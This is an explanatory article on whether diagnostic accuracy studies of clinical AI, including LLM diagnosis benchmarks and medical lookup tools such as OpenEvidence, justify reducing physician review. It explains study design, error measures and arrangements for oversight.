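# Do diagnostic accuracy studies of clinical AI justify less human oversight?

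## What does it mean to say that an AI diagnoses as well as a doctor?

A diagnostic accuracy study compares the results of a test or computer system with the best available account of what the patients had. Researchers have long used these studies to judge blood tests and scans, and they now use them to judge artificial intelligence. Many recent studies report that an AI system names the right diagnosis at least as often as doctors do. Those results have led to a dispute over whether a doctor still needs to check such a system's output.

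In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone will probably do better than doctors who use AI at the cognitive tasks of medicine, such as taking a history or making a diagnosis. They think that a doctor who stays involved to correct the system's errors is likely to make its performance worse, and that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

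The American Medical Association (AMA), the main body representing US doctors, disagrees. In June 2026 its delegates adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not decide on its own, and that physicians should oversee any AI clinicians use in patient care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop."

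Both positions are less absolute than they sound. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four also have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

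The AMA's objection is only partly about accuracy. Whyte doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) describes accountability as something that technology alone cannot provide, an objection that no accuracy figure could resolve. But in October 2026 the AMA also released a framework for AI that performs clinical functions, which accepts that "authority and oversight can evolve" with the evidence, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. So even for the AMA, how much checking is needed is at least partly an empirical question, and much of the available evidence consists of accuracy studies.

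### The parts of an accuracy study

A hospital might want to know whether an AI system can detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, in people who come to the emergency department short of breath. To study this, researchers have to settle three things, and a fourth if they want to compare the system with doctors.

A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, before anyone knows the diagnosis. A retrospective study uses the records of past patients, which is quicker and cheaper. Some researchers instead use vignettes, which are written cases prepared for teaching or testing. The choice affects the measured accuracy, which can mislead when the study's patients differ in kind or severity from those the system will be used on later (spectrum bias).

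Diagnostic accuracy studies need a fixed version of the system under test (the "index test") and a rule for what information it receives.

Diagnostic accuracy studies also need a reference standard, the method that determines the "true" diagnosis. For an embolism, this would usually be a CT scan with contrast dye. If only the patients the system flags are scanned, the study won't count the clots the system missed, a problem called verification bias. For many complaints, no scan or laboratory test settles the diagnosis, so researchers ask experts to judge. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses one such study in virtual urgent care, where experienced physicians decided whether each recommendation was right. Those physicians were not blinded, although blinding is the usual way to keep graders' expectations from affecting their grades.

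The fourth part is the comparator, meaning the doctors, usual care or other system that the researchers compare the AI with. A study without a comparator can measure the AI's accuracy, but it can't show that the AI is "as good as a doctor". If the study does compare the AI with doctors, the claim applies only to those doctors, on those cases, with the tools they had.

STARD, a reporting standard, sets out what researchers should disclose in diagnostic accuracy studies. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, a consensus paper on bowel cancer screening, lists the definitions of both tests, their timing and the flow of patients through the study among its essential items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI. Under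 one item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state the intended use of the system and how it fits into the clinical workflow. This matters for oversight because accuracy that is more than high enough to prompt a doctor to take a second look may be far too low for sending people home.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

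Suppose that 1,000 breathless patients go through the study and that 100 of them have an embolism. The AI flags 90 of those 100, and it also flags 180 of the 900 who have no clot. (The numbers are invented, here and below, wherever this example returns.)

| | Embolism | No embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| AI clears the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

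Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged patient has the disease, which is what a doctor looking at that patient would want to know. Here it is 90 out of 270, or 33%, so two-thirds of the flags are false alarms even though the system finds 90% of the clots.

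Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have an embolism, the same system, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 9 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990. Its positive predictive value would drop to 9 out of 207, or about 4%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the figure most likely to appear in headlines and the least useful. In the table it is 810 out of 1,000, or 81%. A program that classified every patient as clot-free would score 90% and miss every clot.

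"As good as a doctor" is ambiguous for the same reason. Imagine that the comparison doctors, given the same 1,000 patients, find 80 of the clots and raise 45 false alarms. The AI then has better sensitivity than the doctors (90% against 80%) but worse specificity (80% against 95%). Using it would find ten more clots but send 135 more people for a scan they did not need. Which is better depends on how many needless scans one would accept to find one more clot, and that number cannot be learned from the study.

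### What kinds of system are under test

Image-reading systems take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph and return a mark, a label or a probability. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls reading medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and cites randomised trials in support. The embolism table fits these systems well because each image either shows the disease or does not.

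Risk scores use vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to estimate the probability that a patient has or will soon develop a condition such as sepsis. Someone then has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alert. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but causes more false alarms, so a hospital that sets a higher threshold can miss more cases than another hospital using the same score, while having fewer false alarms.

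Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce text, take a description of the patient and return a list of possible diagnoses, usually with the most likely at the top. Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator builds on this by simulating a panel of clinicians who work through a case step by step and choose tests as they go. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that the Orchestrator was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) notes that the comparison took place in a controlled simulation.

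Researchers usually grade such lists by one of two rules. The stricter rule gives credit only if the correct diagnosis comes first, and the looser rule gives credit if it appears anywhere in the top ten. A system that always put the correct diagnosis seventh would score 0% under the stricter rule and 100% under the looser one. According to Medical Economics, one result that Emanuel and colleagues cite uses the stricter rule. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed.

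Neither rule measures anything like specificity. When every case in the set has a diagnosis to find, nobody counts the healthy people the system would have worried, or the tests a doctor would have ordered to check a list of ten possible diagnoses.

The last type looks up medical knowledge. A clinician types a question, perhaps about the dose of a drug in kidney failure, and the system searches guidelines and journals and writes an answer from what it finds. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. A study of such a system may include no patients, only questions and answers that experts accept, so a high score is not diagnostic accuracy as the table defines it. These tools are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives advice while the clinician decides. The AMA wants standards for how the tools attribute their evidence, so that doctors can check it.

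### Degrees of oversight

Human oversight means that a clinician reviews the AI's output, before or after it takes effect, and can change or stop it. Use is autonomous if no clinician has reviewed the case before the output takes effect. Several arrangements fall between full review and none. The embolism example, in which the AI missed 10 clots, shows how much they differ. The last column gives how many of those 10 patients' cases a clinician would see at all.

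| Arrangement | What clinicians do | Cases a clinician sees, of 1,000 | Missed clots a clinician could catch, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | Two people read every case; there is no AI | 1,000, twice over | Does not apply |
| One reader plus AI | One person reads every case independently; the AI is the second reader | 1,000 | 10 |
| Review of every output | One person sees the AI's answer and approves or changes it | 1,000 | 10 |
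| Review of a sample | One person checks one case in ten, at random | 100 | About 1 |
| Review of flagged cases only | One person checks the cases that the AI flags | 270 | 0 |
| No review | Nobody checks | 0 | 0 |

Clinicians will not necessarily catch every clot they could catch. The second and third rows have the same numbers, but the reviewer, unlike the independent reader, has seen the AI's answer, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong (automation bias). Sampling will seldom save an individual patient, especially if the check comes after the fact, but it can show a hospital that the system has started to fail.

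"Flagged" can also mean cases the system is unsure about. The AI in the urgent care study that Sensible Medicine discusses gave no recommendation in 21% of cases, and a clinic could send only those to a doctor. The doctor would then see the hard cases but would not review the ones where the AI was confident and wrong.

So "less oversight" can mean several different changes. A screening programme that replaces its second reader with an AI still has a human look at every image. In the example, a hospital that stops reviewing the patients whom the AI clears saves 73% of the reading but loses any chance of finding the 10 missed clots. Evidence that the first change is safe does very little to show that the second is safe.

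The two sides of the dispute do not always say which change they mean. Emanuel and colleagues object to humans "in (or on) the loop", which covers both the doctor who approves each output and the one who watches the system and steps in when needed. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that AMA policy requires such tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. It is unclear whether a team that audited one case in ten would meet that requirement. The arrangement at the far end of the table already exists, since a resolution put before the AMA cites an AI that renews prescriptions independently.

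### From an accuracy estimate to a decision about review

An accuracy study estimates how often a system is right on a particular set of cases. Removing the human reviewer changes how patients are cared for, and the effect of that change depends on quantities the study did not measure.

Suppose an AI makes E errors per 1,000 patients, and a reviewer corrects a share c of them but also turns k correct outputs into errors. Then E(1 − c) + k errors reach patients with review and E without it, so review reduces errors only if cE is larger than k. On tasks where AI alone is better than doctors alone, Emanuel and colleagues in effect assume that k is larger, while anyone who defends review on grounds of safety assumes that cE is. An accuracy study of the AI alone measures E but not c or k.

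Errors differ in the harm they do, so counting them is not enough either. Suppose the reviewer in the embolism example catches 6 of the 10 missed clots and cancels 100 of the 180 needless scans, but wrongly dismisses 8 of the 90 clots that the AI had found. Total errors fall from 190 to 92, but missed clots rise from 10 to 12. Whether this reviewer is worth having depends on whether two more missed clots are worse than 100 needless scans, and on which clots are missed, since a large one can kill within hours and a very small one may do no harm. If the reviewer wrongly dismissed 3 clots instead of 8, only 7 would be missed, and review would reduce both missed clots and needless scans even though the AI's sensitivity and specificity were unchanged.

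*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary from BMJ Digital Health & AI, compares studies in which AI beats doctors at complex reasoning to licensing exams, because they test reasoning but leave out most of clinical practice. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji draws a similar lesson from decades of attempts to improve hospital quality, which often improved a measurable step without improving care. He asks for real-world comparisons that record what happens to patients. Another accuracy study, however large, would make the estimate of E more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about c, k or the harm of each error.

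## How are comparisons of AI with doctors set up?

The source of the cases, the information given to the AI, the rules for the doctors and the scoring of the answers can each shift the result of a comparison by ten percentage points or more.

### Where the cases come from

Most of the options appear side by side in a paper that *Science* published in April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, put OpenAI's o1 series of LLMs through six experiments. Five used o1-preview, an early release, and the sixth used the finished o1. (An attending physician is fully trained; a resident is still in training.)

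| Task | Cases | Source of the doctors' results | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for published hospital cases | 143 | Earlier study of 101 of the cases | Correct diagnosis in the list in 78.3% | Lower than the AI on the 101 shared cases |
| Write up the reasoning in teaching cases | 20, in four stages each | Earlier study | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | 28 of 80 (attendings), 16 of 72 (residents) |
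| Plan a patient's management | 5 | Earlier trial | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
| Diagnose from unpublished vignettes | 6 | Earlier trial | Median score 97% | Median score 74%; difference not significant |
| Estimate the probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | Earlier survey of 553 practitioners | Similar to the older GPT-4, modestly better overall | Estimates varied much more |
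| Give a second opinion on emergency patients | 76 | Two attendings who took part in the study | 67.1% correct at triage | 55.3% and 50.0% |

Most of the hundreds of physicians in the abstract's baseline are the practitioners from the probability survey. Only two doctors took part in the emergency experiment.

The 143 published cases are clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), in which an expert reasons through a puzzling case. Developers have tested diagnostic programs on such conferences since the 1950s. Because o1-preview's training data may have included published cases, Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before and after the end of that data. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that could easily be chance. But judging from the percentages, only about 34 cases fell after the cut-off, too few to rule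 out a moderate effect of having seen the cases in training. Puzzling cases chosen for publication also differ from those of ordinary patients on a ward, which biases the results whether or not the model has seen the cases.

The emergency cases are closer to hospital practice. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues drew them at random from two weeks of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The hospital had admitted all of these patients, so the set contains nobody who was well enough to go home. The AI and the two attendings read each record as it stood at three points and listed up to five diagnoses each time. The table shows for how many of the 76 patients the list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

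| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better of the two physicians. Wilson's formula gives 95% confidence intervals of 56% to 77% for o1, 44% to 66% for Physician 1 and 39% to 61% for Physician 2. These intervals overlap, but the differences could still be statistically significant because all three assessed the same patients. In their own regression analysis, Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages and none at admission.

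I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

The two physicians differed from each other by four patients at triage and by seven at each later stage, so a different pair could have narrowed or widened the gap.

### What the AI gets to see

In the emergency experiment, the AI and the doctors worked only from text. Giving them the same information allows a clean test of reasoning, but it leaves out what a doctor learns by examining the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that LLMs are "really good at integrating information that a physician curates from other sources" and poor at other parts of diagnosis, such as the physical examination.

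The text also contained other clinicians' opinions. According to the 2024 version by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission record included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. By the last stage, o1 was giving a second opinion on a case that a clinician had already assessed. Its score of 81.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do if no doctor had seen the patient first. A hospital would need to know that before removing the doctor.

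An LLM agent, which can take actions such as opening a record or ordering a test, has to find more of the information itself. Ferber and colleagues tested one called MIRA in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises the design. MIRA, which ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, worked through 574 past emergency cases in a simulated record system. Ten physicians attempted 311 of the same cases. On those 311 cases, MIRA's diagnosis was right in 87.8% (about 273) and the physicians' in 78.1% (about 243).

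MIRA requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures and the physicians 38.3%, so both often reached the right diagnosis without many of them. The task was also easier than emergency medicine, partly because every patient had one of eight diagnoses and the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that also treated the emergency patients in Brodeur and colleagues' study.

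The same model can score very differently on the same cases depending on how they are presented. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models either a full intake summary or a simulated patient to question. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right diagnosis in 63.9% of cases from the summary but in only 29.4% when it had to question the patient. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 percentage points higher with the patient than with the summary. A hospital that wants an AI to take histories therefore can't rely on a score from complete summaries.

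### Which doctors, and what they may look up

Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows how much the rules for the doctors can change a result. Microsoft reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that the first version solved up to 85% of NEJM cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *Science* published a peer-reviewed version, with 304 NEJM cases, in October 2026.

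In the peer-reviewed version, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, written for the Korean news site iNews24, that doctors were right in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web search. Letting doctors look things up, as they do at work, cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 percentage points to 47. Revell's report that MAI-DxO was "more than twice as accurate" matches the comparison with doctors who had references.

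Even those doctors lacked help they would have in a hospital. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a report from the technology site TechCrunch, they were general practitioners and internists working alone, while specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. To decide whether a specialist team should still review the AI's output, a hospital would have to test the AI against such a team.

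The comparator can also be another AI. GPT-5 with a short prompt and no orchestrator scored 78.9% at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case, according to UA.News. Adding the orchestrator raised the score by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000. With the newer GPT-5.5, the orchestrator raised accuracy from 72% to almost 87%, Inc. Russia reported, but on emergency cases the model scored about 85% with or without it. Most of the lead over doctors therefore comes from the underlying model.

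On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%. These cases also came from past records. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. When a record did not contain the answer to a question, the simulation could generate a fictional one.

Doctors can be at a disadvantage even without explicit restrictions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists a study by Tu and colleagues (2025), in which a Google system and 20 primary care physicians consulted with patient actors by text chat. The AI put the correct diagnosis first in 78% of consultations and the physicians in 66%. The physicians were not used to text chat, so some of the 12-point gap may be due to the medium.

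Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a more realistic comparator. They compared the answers of ten LLMs that can read both text and images with the diagnoses that doctors had recorded on the wards of Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The ward doctors had met their patients and had whatever help the hospital could offer. They were also working under pressure and writing notes for colleagues, and did not know that anyone would grade their diagnoses.

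### How the answers are scored

Brodeur and colleagues scored the same o1-preview answers to the NEJM cases in three ways and got quite different figures. The model's first diagnosis was correct in 52% of cases, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3%. The figure rises to 97.9% if very close or potentially helpful suggestions also count.

The researchers graded the lists of diagnoses on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis). In the emergency experiment, they counted a 4 or a 5 as correct. Two physicians settled each patient's final diagnosis by reading the full record, including later visits, and then graded the lists. The researchers put every list into a common format to hide who had written it. This seems to have worked, since the two graders answered "can't tell" in 84% and 94% of cases when asked to guess. But the graders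 gave the same score only 54% of the time before discussing their disagreements, so the scores often depended on individual judgement.

The largest gap in the paper is for management plans, where o1-preview scored 89% and doctors scored 34% on five vignettes. The doctors' score comes from an earlier randomised trial in which 46 physicians with conventional resources, such as reference works and internet search, completed 197 cases. For the new experiment, two graders used the trial's scoring guide to mark only o1-preview's answers. No doctors' answers were mixed in, so the graders were not blind to whether a doctor or the model had written what they were marking.

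Scoring guides of this kind can reward long lists. If correct actions earn points and needless ones lose none, a model that writes out every sensible step will outscore a busy doctor who writes down only the three that matter. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 also writes fluently and its median score on the same cases was only 42%. The estimated difference between o1-preview and the doctors was 48.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5). This is strong evidence of a difference on these five cases, but they cannot represent the range of decisions doctors make on a ward.

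The Johannesburg study needed over 10,000 scores, too many for people to produce. Bassett and colleagues collected 539 records and had pairs of senior specialists set the reference standard for 300 of them. Each specialist worked alone before the pair agreed on a diagnosis, and they saw what the ward had written only afterwards. The researchers drew 139 of the 300 cases at random, with some balancing across types of disease, and chose the other 161 because the models and the ward disagreed most about them.

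A jury of three LLMs then scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the specialists' diagnosis. All ten models scored higher than the ward on diagnosis and on safety. GPT-5.1 did best, and the ward's answer beat it in at most 18% of cases.

The choice of disputed cases doesn't explain the result, because the ward also came last on the other 139. The jury is harder to assess, in part because its three members were among the ten models being tested. The researchers found no sign that a juror favoured its own answers, and the jury agreed with the specialists slightly better than a second human panel did. But LLMs may generally give higher scores to answers written in the style of an LLM, and specialists gave full scores to only 30 of the ward's diagnoses, which leaves little to check the jury against. A fifth of the combined score depended on the list of alternative diagnoses, which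 ward notes often lacked.

### What a diagnosis score leaves out

A diagnosis can be right even if the AI never asked about a crucial symptom or ordered the test that would confirm it. Fang and colleagues built their benchmark to measure such omissions. Clinicians in Canada and China wrote 333 tasks, each with a simulated patient and a hidden list of requirements. To pass, a model has to name the diagnosis, use all the required tools (such as one for ordering blood tests), respect any limits on what it may do, and ask about every topic the case's author considered essential.

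Claude Opus 5 named the right diagnosis in 90.7% of the tasks but met every requirement in only 29.4% (98 of 333). On average, it covered 89.9% of the essential topics, but it completed all the required tool use in only 44.1% of tasks. GPT-5.3-codex named the right diagnosis in 84.4% of tasks but met every requirement in only 3.6%.

Some of this gap comes from the all-or-nothing rule. The median task has five required tools and four essential topics. A model that met each of the nine requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all nine in only 39% of tasks. The requirements also reflect one author's view of good practice, and a competent doctor might skip some of them. The omissions still matter for oversight, because a reviewer who sees only the AI's final diagnosis would approve most of these cases without learning that a test was missing.

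A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which diagnoses the AI misses. In the teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the lists made at triage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for the doctors. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticised the emergency experiment for not analysing where, or for whom, the model fails. Its errors could be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English without changing the average.

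### Model versions and reporting guidelines

The models in these studies differ widely in age. Brodeur and colleagues and Ferber and colleagues tested models from 2024, which their makers have since replaced several times. The Johannesburg study used models from 2025, and Microsoft's best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Of these studies, only KlinikeBench includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In that study, GPT-4o named 66.4% of diagnoses and GPT-6 Astra named 87.4%, so the older studies probably understate what current models can do. But newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 on Microsoft's NEJM cases when given a short prompt.

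STARD-AI, the reporting guideline by Sounderajah and colleagues, is meant to make such differences visible. It keeps the general STARD requirements that researchers report how they selected cases, how they chose the sample size, what the people setting the reference standard knew about the AI's answers, and how they handled missing results. It adds items on the data, on the AI system and its evaluation, and on bias between groups of patients. The guideline covers only reporting, so a study could follow it and still compare an AI with doctors who were not allowed to consult a textbook.

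Disclosure lets readers find problems. Bassett and colleagues state that they ran every model in October 2025, but the version of GPT-5.1 they list is dated November. They also report that the two Claude models returned a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, mainly because these models could not accept more than 100 images at a time. The study's scores cover only the cases a model answered, whereas in a hospital someone would have to diagnose the rest.

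## How are systems that look up medical knowledge tested?

Doctors also use AI to look things up, as they would use a textbook. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. Its maker estimates that about 40% of physicians use it, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). UpToDate and ClinicalKey, reference works that many hospitals subscribe to, now have AI versions too. Researchers testing these tools have no patient's diagnosis to use as the reference standard, so they usually have to judge the text of the answer.

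### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose one of the patients with a pulmonary embolism also has severe kidney failure, and the doctor asks what dose of enoxaparin to give. Enoxaparin is an injected anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. The kidneys clear it from the body, so when they are failing, a normal dose can build up and cause bleeding. The usual treatment dose on the US label is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, reduced to once a day in severe kidney failure.

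In a typical retrieval-augmented system, the developer first splits a library of guidelines, drug labels and journal articles into short passages. The system searches for passages that resemble the doctor's question in wording or meaning, ranks them and keeps the best few. An LLM receives those passages with the question, writes an answer and cites a source for each claim. The doctor then applies the answer to the patient. Errors can occur at every step, and each kind needs its own measure.

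| Step | An error in the enoxaparin example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The system finds a guideline on embolism but not the label's section on kidney failure, and gives the 12-hourly dose | Share of the relevant documents found |
| Ranking | An old hospital protocol without the kidney adjustment ranks above the current one | Share of the top passages that are relevant and up to date |
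| Writing | The LLM confuses the treatment dose with the 30 mg a day that the label gives for preventing clots | Correctness, and completeness (the share of necessary points in the answer) |
| Citing | The dose is right, but the reference leads to a trial that excluded patients with severe kidney failure | Share of claims that their citation supports |
| Applying | The dose is right for kidney failure, but last month this patient's platelets fell dangerously after heparin, a closely related drug, so enoxaparin is unsafe | Potential for harm, judged by someone who knows the case |

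A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the LLM learned the right dose in training, its answer is correct even though the search failed, and the failure will show only when somebody asks about a newer drug. If the system relies on the old protocol, its answer may give twice the proper daily dose even though the citation supports every sentence. An answer made up of ten true, well-cited sentences can also omit the most important warning and still score 100% on citation support, because that measure covers only the sentences in the answer.

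### Whether the references are real

Early chatbots sometimes invented references, so researchers have checked for this first. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) sent OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. This is good evidence that the references exist, but they did not test whether the references support the claims, which a doctor relying on the answer needs to know.

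The tool returned about 33 references per prompt, far more than a doctor on a ward round could open. Finding the relevant passage takes further work. In *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, a small study of a tool for influenza in children, all five physicians who tried it could find the source publications, but one could not find the passage that held the evidence. The study also drew most of its test questions from the evidence the tool was built on, so the test could not show what that evidence lacked.

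### Who tests the commercial tools

The companies publish some of the comparisons themselves. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) reports 1,315 side-by-side ratings in which physicians who had a preference chose the company's DoxGPT more than twice as often as its rivals. In 67% of the ratings, though, physicians marked the two answers as nearly the same or one as only a bit better.

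Academic tests of OpenEvidence have mostly been small. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of the literature up to January 2026, found 11 studies. The tool did best on structured questions that a guideline covers, while its accuracy varied on complex cases. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, who were also the study's authors, looked up ten common conditions. They rated 88% of the results as completely or almost entirely accurate, but the corresponding figure for comprehensiveness was only 73%.

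Two larger studies compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose LLMs and reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that the general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models in June 2026. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, found that OpenEvidence beat the general models. The table compares the parts of the two studies that used real questions from doctors. Its information on the *Nature Medicine* version comes from accounts by Spichak, Feng and colleagues, and the German technology site heise.

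| | Vishwanath and colleagues, revised version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT system | 620, from users of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians from one institution, three per answer | 149 physicians from 36 US states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Score each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers side by side |
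| Who ran the study | Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group | University researchers planned the study with OpenEvidence and did the analysis; OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the graders |
| Best system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from users of one kind of tool, and that kind of tool performed best. Doctors may take different problems to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence, so each set of questions would favour the system built for those problems.

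The source of the questions can't fully explain the reversal, because the two teams also disagreed on questions from HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations. heise's *Medicine* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 in the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence 62.6 and UpToDate Expert AI 61.3. A panel of three AI models graded the answers. On HealthBench questions, Feng and colleagues' specialists judged OpenEvidence more accurate than its rival 14 percentage points more often than they judged it less accurate. The teams tested different versions of some models, but the choice of grader probably explains much of the reversal.

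Both studies have weaknesses that affect how much to trust their results. OpenEvidence demanded that the *Nature Medicine* paper be retracted and, according to Spichak, alleged that the researchers had wanted access to OpenEvidence for a competing in-house tool. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stands by the results and the disclosures. UpToDate objected that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. In the other study, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also preferred its answers, so habit doesn't explain the result.

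Even if Feng and colleagues are right about the ranking, a hospital can't learn from their study how often OpenEvidence is wrong. Its win rate on accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, but a wrong answer can win if the other answer is worse. The ratings of sources need particular caution because two-thirds of the graders had to judge which answer rested on more authoritative sources without seeing the citations. Graders spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison, too little time for much checking. Specialists who rated the same pair of answers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on which was easier to verify.

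Neither team tested ClinicalKey AI or a system that a hospital had built for itself. A hospital using one of those can't assume its tool would score the same as OpenEvidence or UpToDate, because the tool searches a different library and may use a different LLM. OpenEvidence's scores may also soon be out of date. The company gives no version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify the version they tested only by date, 15 June 2026.

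### What would happen if somebody followed the advice

The NOHARM benchmark is more relevant to oversight because it estimates the harm an answer could do if somebody acted on it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a Stanford specialist for advice. Physicians altered identifying details. Eight LLMs then proposed good and bad actions a doctor might take, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 options, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic.

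Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option on a scale from 1 to 9. Recommending an option rated 3 or lower counted as a harm of commission, and leaving out an option rated 7 or higher counted as a harm of omission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

Of the 31 models in the first version, the worst made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, and harmful advice made up the rest. When harmful errors of all severities were combined, the split was almost even. Part of the imbalance among severe errors comes from the way the test works, since a program that chose options at random also made about 64% of its severe errors by omission.

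A revised version from July 2026 covers 20 LLMs and four clinical lookup tools. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, compared with 37% for recommending nothing at all. Omissions made up over 80% of severe errors. The lookup tools did better overall than the general LLMs, which needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to perform at their best. The medical reference company AMBOSS advertises in its *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its tool came first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health, but the differences among the four were not statistically significant.

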